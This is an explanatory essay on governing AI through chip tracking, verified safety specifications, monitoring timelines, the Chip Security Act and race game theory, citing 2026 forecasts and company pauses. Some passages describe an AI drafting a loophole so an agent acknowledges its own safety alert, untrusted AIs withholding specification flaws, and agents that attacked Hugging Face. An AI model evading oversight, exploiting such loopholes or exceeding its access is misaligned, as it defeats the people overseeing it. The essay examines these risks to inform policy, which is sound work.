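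A strict proof mandate would also block safe jobs whose proofs nobody could find. For the computing limit, the processor could run such a job anyway and rely on its counter to enforce the limit. For a rule that the processor can't monitor, the regulator would have to either allow unproved jobs or block some harmless ones.

### Prototypes and the Chip Security Act

Engineers had built only pieces of this hardware when Petrie and Aarne surveyed the field in April 2025. One flexHEG prototype measured a chip's power use in detail. Nvidia had released an early version of *confidential computing*, which encrypts work on its chips and produces attestations. It worked only for a single server, and Nvidia didn't claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using similar features to create signed records of how a developer had trained a model. These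 records can show what a chip did, but they can't stop the owner from running something else.

American policy in 2026 concentrated on the much simpler question of where exported chips are. One way to find out is to send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer as long as the key that signs the replies stays inside the chip.

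The US Chip Security Act would require some way to detect whether advanced chips have been diverted to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill would also require companies to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

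The committee's version of the Chip Security Act doesn't make tracking hardware compulsory, although news reports often call it a location-tracking law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The committee's version also doesn't require a remote off switch, and it lets the Commerce Secretary waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

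The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

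Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. At the end of November 2026, it announced that customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where its processors are for government audits. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders finalised an agreement that same week to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century, so the Act was likely to become law, but it hadn't by 4 December.

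The Act would not require any chip to check a proof or refuse a job. It could increase demand for chips with protected keys and reliable attestations, which a flexHEG would also need. But a single government would control the requirements, so a rival state would have little reason to trust the resulting hardware in a treaty.

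## Could a mandate or agreement be working before a fast takeoff?

Only parts of a mandate or agreement could be working before a fast takeoff if the shortest forecasts made in 2026 are right. Several forecasters think AI could take over AI research in 2027. Secure new chips would take at least two years to design and install, and the European Union took more than three years just to pass its AI Act. Sufficiently alarmed governments could register chips and send in inspectors within about a year. AI can now write many proofs quickly, but that won't bring a rule into force any sooner if the law or chips it needs aren't ready.

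### How long the technology would take

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long states would need to design and introduce various measures:

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| A register of AI chips, their owners and their locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspections of chip factories | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | 1–2 years |
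| A secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger security, including the time to replace old ones | 2–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| Provably safe AI | 3–15 years |

They use "provably safe AI" to mean formally verifying AI agents, and the AIs that oversee them, so that an agent provably stays within a safety specification. They list this among the projects whose technical problems fewer than 200 experts could probably solve in a year. That is hard to reconcile with a range of 3 to 15 years, so the range mostly reflects how little they know about the timing.

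All these estimates assume that governments around the world are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. The estimates are also two years old, but secure hardware is probably not two years closer, since engineers had built only pieces of it when Petrie and Aarne surveyed the field in 2025.

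Other researchers broadly agree that checks using existing technology could come first. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately with current technology. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some network taps and sensors to existing chips. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but would need a few years of serious effort to verify rules about AI in data centres.

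Switching to secure chips would be slow, partly because they have to displace the old ones. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and every chip made from today is secure. Secure chips would provide half of all computing power after one year, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. But the old chips, except those that wear out, could still do as much work as all the world's chips can do today, enough to train today's frontier models. Somebody would have to guard, modify or retire them, however small their share became.

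Adding a secure processor to existing chips avoids that wait. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop it and another year to manufacture and install it. Inspectors would first have to find the chips.

They also describe a form of monitoring that needs no change to the chips and might be ready in less than two years. While the host runs a permitted job, such as answering users' questions with a known model, it lets inspectors read the code and record the chips' power use and network traffic. The inspectors train a classifier on those recordings. From then on they need only the measurements, and they ask to see the code again if the pattern changes.

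Without such recordings, a host could disguise forbidden training quite easily. Suppose training keeps chips busy 40 per cent of the time and answering questions keeps them busy 20 per cent. The host could make the two look alike by training at half the normal intensity. The run would take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept. Recordings from the host's own machines make the disguise harder, because the training has to match a much more specific pattern. Nobody knows how well this would work against a state trying to defeat it.

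### How long laws and treaties take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In 2026 the EU moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, so the first of these rules will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

A major reason for the delay was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies would follow to comply. A proof mandate would be even more vulnerable to this problem, because a company can make a reasonable attempt to follow a vague legal duty but can't prove a theorem until someone has stated it.

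Lawmakers can move faster when they are worried or when a bill requires less. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added some after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies had to comply from August 2025, less than three years after the release. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, but it mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before he signed SB 53.

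Arms control has a similarly mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in November 1981. The Soviet side walked out in 1983, and the two countries didn't sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty until December 1987. Inspectors started work in July 1988, more than six and a half years after the talks began but less than seven months after the signing. The inspectors' X-ray scanner for checking missiles leaving a Soviet factory wasn't working until early 1990.

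New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took only about two years from the first talks to the first inspections. Both countries had experienced inspectors, and the negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from an earlier treaty, whereas AI negotiators have no earlier AI treaty to copy.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster or near miss could speed up an agreement, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Within ten months of that crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they moved so quickly partly because they left out underground tests, after failing to agree on inspections. Two frightened governments might likewise sign an AI agreement within a year but leave out the parts that are hardest to verify.

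### How soon AI might automate its own research

Many researchers expect a fast takeoff to begin when AI can do AI research without people. Each new system could then help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rules that took effect after that point might still help, but developers could release new kinds of systems faster than regulators could update the specifications.

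In November 2026 several forecasters concluded that this point might be close. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that their plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

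Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

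The same group has repeatedly revised its forecasts. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development in 2027. By January 2026 the group's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward its forecasts for an "Automated Coder" by more than a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The milestones differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but a forecast that moves this much in a year could easily move again.

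In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some people overreacted to the METR report. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

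Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that standard tests exaggerate progress because they use tidy tasks that a computer can score. In data OpenAI has published on the tasks its own staff give to AI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

Naam's evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. AI might also speed up research by doing many short tasks, without ever completing a long one alone. By late 2026, each OpenAI researcher managed almost six eight-hour days' worth of AI work per day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The figure comes from a letter that Britain's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 30 November, as reported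 by Inc. Russia. The institute warned that progress could speed up sharply in 2027, but said that shortages of computing power and data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it.

| Forecaster | Date | What would happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Even odds by mid-2028 |
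| Clark, in The Decoder | May 2026 | AI trains a more powerful successor with no human involved | 30 per cent by 2027, about 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same | In 2027, somewhat below 50 per cent |
| AI Security Institute, in Inc. Russia | November 2026 | AI's help with research sharply speeds up progress | Possible in 2027, with no probability given |
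| Naam | Late 2026 | AI completes very long research tasks alone | Much later than the other forecasts imply |

A government can act without deciding which forecaster is right. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it won't be ready in time for crucial events in 2027, and also bad if it fails when those events come later. A regulator could follow this advice by starting with measures that are ready now while continuing to develop the slower ones.

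### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a government wants AI chips to refuse work that breaks a computing limit. Passing the law takes 24 months, writing and proving the software takes 12, and designing and installing new chips takes 36. All three begin together. Once they have all finished, operators need 6 months of commissioning, in which they test the system on real work and fix false alarms. The total is

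> max(24, 12, 36) + 6 = 42 months.

These durations are invented to show which step determines the total time, which in this example is the chips. If AI cut the proof work from 12 months to 1, the total would still be 42 months. If the government used existing chips and took 12 months to add monitoring to them, the total would fall to 30 months, and the law would be the limiting step.

The calculation assumes that engineers can start on the proofs before the law has passed. But the law, or a regulator acting under it, may have to settle the specification first. On existing chips, the total would then be 24 + 12 + 6 = 42 months, and the added monitoring would have saved no time. Cutting the proof work from 12 months to 1 would bring the total down to 31.

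| Plan | Law | Proofs | Hardware | Commissioning | Total | Working by, if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 24 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 42 months | Mid-2030 |
| New chips, AI writes the proofs | 24 | 1 | 36 | 6 | 42 months | Mid-2030 |
| Existing chips with monitoring | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 30 months | Mid-2029 |
| Existing chips, proofs wait for the law | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 42 months | Mid-2030 |
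| Existing chips, proofs wait for the law, AI writes them | 24 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 31 months | Mid-2029 |
| Law, proofs and monitoring equipment prepared in advance | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 months | End of 2027 |

Every plan that starts from nothing finishes after the end of 2028, by which time Clark thinks AI will probably be able to train its own successors. If Naam is right, any of these plans might finish in time. The last row shows how much preparation could achieve if only installation and commissioning remained when the government decided to act.

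### Can AI do the work in time?

Omohundro argues that programmers won't need to learn formal verification, because they can ask an AI to write verified code for them. In his view, if AI progresses as fast as the boldest forecasts suggest, the ability to build safe infrastructure will also grow quickly. People would mainly have to decide what they want, and they can do that before AI becomes dangerous.

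Critics accept that AI will be good at writing proofs, but say the hard parts come earlier, in modeling the world and specifying what counts as safe. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing models detailed enough for a proof about human health. The critics argue that because an AGI is only about as capable as a human expert, adding many AGIs wouldn't transform this work in the near term. Only a superintelligence might, and a safety method that depends on one would come too late.

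This argument underestimates what thousands of fast, tireless experts could do. It also predates much of the recent progress. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified an operating system in 102 days with help from AI that falls short of AGI. For proofs about sandboxes, access controls and computing limits, AI help has arrived before a fast takeoff. The critics are still right about claims such as "this DNA sequence will not harm anyone", which depend on slow experiments.

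AI could also shorten other steps, such as drafting specifications, writing monitoring software, comparing national laws and searching a chip's design for weaknesses. But it can't do much to shorten the months that a factory needs to make a chip, or the time that technicians need to fit sensors in hundreds of buildings. Security experts also have to attack real enclosures with drills and chemicals to find out whether they resist tampering. An AI could quickly propose a compromise between two governments, but ministers and parliaments would still have to accept it, and a state that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres would still refuse to admit them.

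Faster AI progress also makes the task harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. A monitoring system finished in 2029 would have to resist the attackers that exist by then. Developers may also change their training methods in the meantime. For example, if most training compute went into generating practice material, which needs much less communication between chips, slow links would do far less to prevent training.

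### Why people have to check the specification

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust. ARIA also hopes to use proof checkers in training, because they are much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of test cases.

No program can check whether a specification matches what people want. The program would need a description of what they want in a form it could check, but people haven't written one, and any such description would itself be the specification.

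Under the rule described earlier, a training run must pause unless a named person acknowledges a safety alert within ten minutes. An AI drafting the specification might write "an authorised account" instead of "a named person". AI agents also have authorised accounts, so an agent could acknowledge its own alert and let the run continue. The AI could then write a control program that fully meets this specification, with a valid proof, and the checker would accept it. The wording would be equally harmful whether the AI chose it by accident or on purpose.

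An untrusted AI can still help find such mistakes. A regulator could ask several AIs, preferably from rival companies, to describe a situation that satisfies the specification but that nobody would want. A person can easily judge an answer such as "an agent acknowledges the alert". If the AIs report nothing, the specification may still be flawed, because they may have missed a mistake or withheld it.

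This matters even more if AI systems build their own successors. Clark points out that small errors compound over generations. A technique that is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation is about 95 per cent accurate after 50 generations (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95) and about 60 per cent accurate after 500. Formal checking wouldn't decay like this, because each generation would have to satisfy the same specification under the same checker. But an error in the specification would also survive unchanged, and each generation would be better at exploiting it. People therefore need to work on the specification before a takeoff starts.

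### What governments could prepare now

Omohundro suspects that society won't replace its insecure infrastructure until a disaster forces it to. He thinks governments would be more likely to adopt provably safe designs then if the designs already existed. That is a good reason to do the slow work early, even if no government is yet willing to pass a mandate.

Publishing *draft specifications* would be the cheapest preparation. Omohundro notes that many simple requirements apply to nearly all software, such as never reading memory outside the permitted area and never exposing private information. A standards body could publish specifications for these requirements and for a sandbox, a computing meter and an access program. Critics and AI systems could then spend a year looking for loopholes before any law relied on the specifications. Having them ready would also avoid a delay like the one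 unfinished standards caused in Europe.

Engineers could build and attack *verified components* during the same period. ARIA turned to cybersecurity partly because software gives much faster feedback than physical infrastructure. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which would protect the internet connections now used by power grids and water systems.

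*Monitoring equipment* needs more time. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes with companies and tests by teams of attackers. A government could fit network taps and power sensors in one of its own data centres, run permitted and forbidden jobs there, and measure how often inspectors told them apart and how often permitted jobs triggered an alarm.

Scher and Thiergart list further work that states can't do at short notice, including tracking the chips that companies already own and developing chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them. They expect developing these chips to take at least two years. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres off military sites, which is easy now but would be expensive later. Inspections at military sites would be more likely to leak sensitive information, and verification could be much harder.

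Some of these opportunities will disappear. It is practical to track chips while only a few factories can make them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chip manufacturing won't stay this concentrated indefinitely.

Legislators could also pass a law now that takes effect only under stated conditions. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so the procedure didn't settle the dispute, but it allowed the sanctions to return without a new agreement.

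An AI law would need a trigger that officials could measure. "AI doubles the pace of research" would be a poor choice, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, which would have left it unclear whether the law applied. Companies also hold the evidence about the pace of research. The AI Security Institute warned that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn about new abilities late.

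Events are easier to establish. A better trigger might be:

> If an AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer outside its developer's control, every developer above the computing threshold must use an approved sandbox within 90 days.

The attack on Hugging Face would have met this condition. A law could combine several such triggers with a deadline, so that the rule would take effect on a fixed date even if nothing had gone wrong. Without the deadline, a dangerous system that caused no visible incident would never trigger the rule.

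### Halting development to gain time

A halt could begin sooner than a proof mandate because nobody would have to prove that a system was safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, includes a full draft of an agreement for such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

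The limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing. An Nvidia H100 chip can realistically perform 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in 23 days. It would take 16 of them about two weeks to reach the level that needs approval. Inspectors would therefore have to track fairly small groups of chips as well as giant data centres.

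Some of this would be simple, because an owner can show that chips aren't training anything by unplugging them. Scher and Thiergart observe that chips stacked on a table are obviously not in use. The other half of the draft agreement, which restricts research towards superintelligence, would be much harder to enforce. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and a person can think of one without using any chips. The draft relies on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers to stop such research.

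In the schedule above, the secure chips are ready after 42 months. If inspectors could begin enforcing a halt after 12 months, the halt would have to last 30 months. If better algorithms continued to halve the computing needed each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations at the end of the halt would produce a model that would have needed nearly 6 × 10²⁴ at the start, more than DeepSeek-R1 used. The coalition would have to lower the limit during the halt or succeed in restricting research.

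One country could not gain that much time alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Six months would be enough to bring an existing monitoring system into operation, but not to build one.

They also acknowledge that a halt would give up some of AI's benefits and America's technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these serious drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. Their halt would last until developers could make superintelligence safe, which could take decades, so it is a much bigger commitment than a pause to finish some equipment.

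How long a halt has to last depends on what states are waiting for. Verified sandboxes and meters might be ready within a year or two, and secure chips within five. If states decided to wait for provably safe AI, the halt would last 3 to 15 years by Scher and Thiergart's range, with no assurance that the proofs would exist by then. An agreement should therefore specify the conditions for ending the halt as precisely as those for starting it.

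## Would racing companies and states accept such rules?

Racing companies and states might accept rules that place little burden on them and also bind their rivals, but no leading AI company or government has agreed to a proof mandate. Proofs can make cheating easier to detect and give each side more reason to expect the other to comply, but they don't create penalties for cheating or make winning the race less valuable. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and the United States and China began official talks on AI risks. Neither country has publicly agreed to let the other check its computing.

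### What compliance would cost

A company that complies with a safety rule may lose time, money and capability. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which safe developers bear an extra cost and unsafe ones work faster. If a breakthrough takes safe developers 100 rounds, unsafe developers working 1.5 times as fast reach it in 67.

Delay probably matters most to the leading company. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and proving each model compliant takes two months. If it can develop the next model while it works on the proof for the current one, it loses two months of its lead only once. If it can't start the next model until the proof is ready, it loses two months with every model, and its lead is gone after three. Companies would therefore resist a rule that delays training much more than one that delays only release.

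Proving narrow claims costs little. At Solberg's prices, 300 proofs of what an open model computed cost about $19. A company can lose far more through reduced capability. It might have to replace a fast algorithm with a slower one that is easier to verify, or serve a whole-number version of its model. If the law required a proof that a frontier model is safe, the company would lose the entire product, because nobody can supply that proof.

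Developers are tempted to skimp on safety when the extra cost of making AI safe, which researchers call the *safety tax*, is high. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proofs could become less expensive over time. A company presumably has to repeat a full set of tests for every new model, whereas a good specification and a good verification tool could be reused for many models, so most of the cost would come at the beginning.

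Suppose the specifications and tools cost $60 million, verifying each model then costs $2 million, and testing a model instead costs $20 million. Proofs for the first model cost $62 million, but the average over ten models is $8 million, which is less than the cost of tests. If developers have to redo half of this initial work for each new model, proofs for every model after the first cost $32 million, and the average over ten is $35 million. With these figures, proofs are cheaper than tests for later models only if developers redo less than 30 per cent of the work each time.

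How much of a proof companies must redo for each new model depends on what they are proving. A sandbox or a computing meter can keep its specification from one model to the next, but a specification of what a model may do in the world will need frequent revision. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, each of which could require changes to the world model. Their claim is convincing for the software around a model but doubtful for the model's behaviour.

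Governments may also have to pay the first $60 million for writing the specifications, because every company would rather let a rival write them and then copy the result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A proof mandate without public funding would strengthen their case, since the sum would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but prohibitive for a start-up.

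### When cheating pays

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to comply with a rule or secretly break it. In this table, A's payoff comes first:

| | B complies | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. A does better by cheating in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both complied. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

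Now suppose that inspectors catch each cheat with probability *p*, and that a cheat they catch loses *F*. Cheating still gains A 1, whatever B does, but it costs A *pF* on average. Complying is therefore A's best reply whenever

> *pF* ≥ 1.

If the penalty is 2, inspectors need at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If they have a 95 per cent chance, a penalty of about 1.05 is enough.

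Proofs can raise *p*, the probability that inspectors catch a cheat, to at most 1. If the penalty *F*, measured as a multiple of the gain from cheating, is less than 1, even perfect inspectors won't deter anyone. False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *a*, deterrence requires (*p* − *a*)*F* ≥ 1. With a penalty of 2 and a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation, inspectors need a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat instead of 50 per cent.

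The value of winning matters just as much. If A could gain 10 instead of 4 by cheating while B complied, *pF* would have to be at least 7. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argue that an AI race could be "winner-take-all" if it led to an *intelligence explosion*, a fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement. A state that started one a few months before its rivals might soon be many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. By contrast, the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States and still became a superpower.

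Someone who won the race in secret might also escape the penalty. States can punish violators of a nuclear agreement after the fact, but Shulman and Armstrong point out that a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand sanctions. For such a race, *p* has to be the chance of catching a cheat in time to stop it. That time could be short. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) discusses the argument that events would move too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise.

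### When trust is enough

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model, because racing may not be in a state's own interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that one state's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race too.

Suppose both sides believe that an AI built in a hurry could ruin whoever builds it. Joint compliance might then be worth 4 to each, and a lone cheat might get only 3. The other payoffs stay the same, and there is no penalty. If A thinks B will comply with probability *q*, A's average payoffs are:

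> complying: 4*q*
> cheating: 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Complying is at least as good as cheating for a side that puts the probability *q* of the other side complying at one half or more. If both sides are that confident, both comply without needing threats. If neither side is that confident, both cheat, and each side's distrust turns out to be correct.

Proofs can help by raising *q*, but A has to predict what B will do next, and a proof about last month's computing covers only what B has already done. Hardware that locks B into a rule for a fixed period would give A a better reason for confidence than any number of such proofs.

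The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A believes the first set of payoffs is correct and B believes the second is. With no penalty, A will cheat whatever B does. If B realises this, B will cheat too, because its payoff will be 1 instead of 0. One side's scepticism about the risks is enough to start a race, even if the other side would gladly have complied.

### What race models add

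*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In a simple version with two teams, the winner is the team with the highest score for ability minus safety, where safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, so a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

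Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader is too careful, the other team can overtake it by being slightly less careful. The highest safety level at which the leader can still expect to win is its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, that safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

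Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. Information about the teams' abilities can also increase it, since a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. An inspection scheme should therefore reveal whether a state has complied and as little as possible about how advanced its AI is, a task to which zero-knowledge proofs are well suited.

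In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the level of danger can decide whether two companies race. Each company can increase its AI's capabilities at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. A company that develops faster than safety research earns higher profits but risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed. If racing ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster, the formulas in the paper give two cutoffs:

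- Below a risk of 5 per cent a year, the companies can't sustain a slower pace, because each would rather race.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10 per cent, racing regardless of the other's conduct is no longer an equilibrium. A company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

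If safety research advanced at 90 per cent of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1 and 2 per cent. Tools that speed up safety work, including proof-writing AI, could therefore make restraint easier to sustain even if they never detect cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a company can hide its progress until it releases a model. They use the first set of figures and assume that companies discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. If the risk from racing is 9 per cent a year, restraint can survive even if cheating goes undetected for about six years. If the risk is 6 per cent, the limit is about ten months. Inspectors therefore have to work fastest when companies consider racing only moderately dangerous. These figures are illustrative, and the model assumes that companies know the risk, whereas real companies disagree about it.

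Faster detection can also undermine an agreement to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related model in which a company that stops can't start again. Each company would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Better monitoring shortens the wait for that confirmation, which makes waiting more attractive. At moderate levels of trust, improving monitoring can therefore at first destroy an agreement to stop immediately, though very fast monitoring restores it. With too little trust, both companies keep going until disaster strikes. A treaty could reduce this problem by giving both sides the same stopping date and having inspectors confirm both stops at once.

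People don't always weigh risks as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind could all lead people to choose unsafely, apart from their attitude to risk. The participants had far less at stake than a chief executive or a president, but the result suggests that reassurance about a rival may do more good than more warnings about danger.

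### What companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to *Racing to Ruin*, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, their companies are in the second game, where each complies if it expects the other to.

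Anthropic's policy soon moved the same way. In February the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics could fairly call this a broken promise, but the models also predict this behavior from a company that doubts its rivals would stop.

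In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry would coordinate on the pace of progress.
3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support for pacing the frontier. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

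A company can take the first step alone because outside evaluators cost little and don't slow it down much. The other two steps require rivals to act as well, and the commitments did not extend to them. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

Some companies did slow down on their own. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a much broader training pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

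These pauses are good evidence that some companies will slow down while their rivals continue. But each followed a dangerous incident or a failed internal test, and the company decided for itself when to start again. A proof mandate would make a company stop whenever it lacked a proof, even if its engineers had found nothing wrong.

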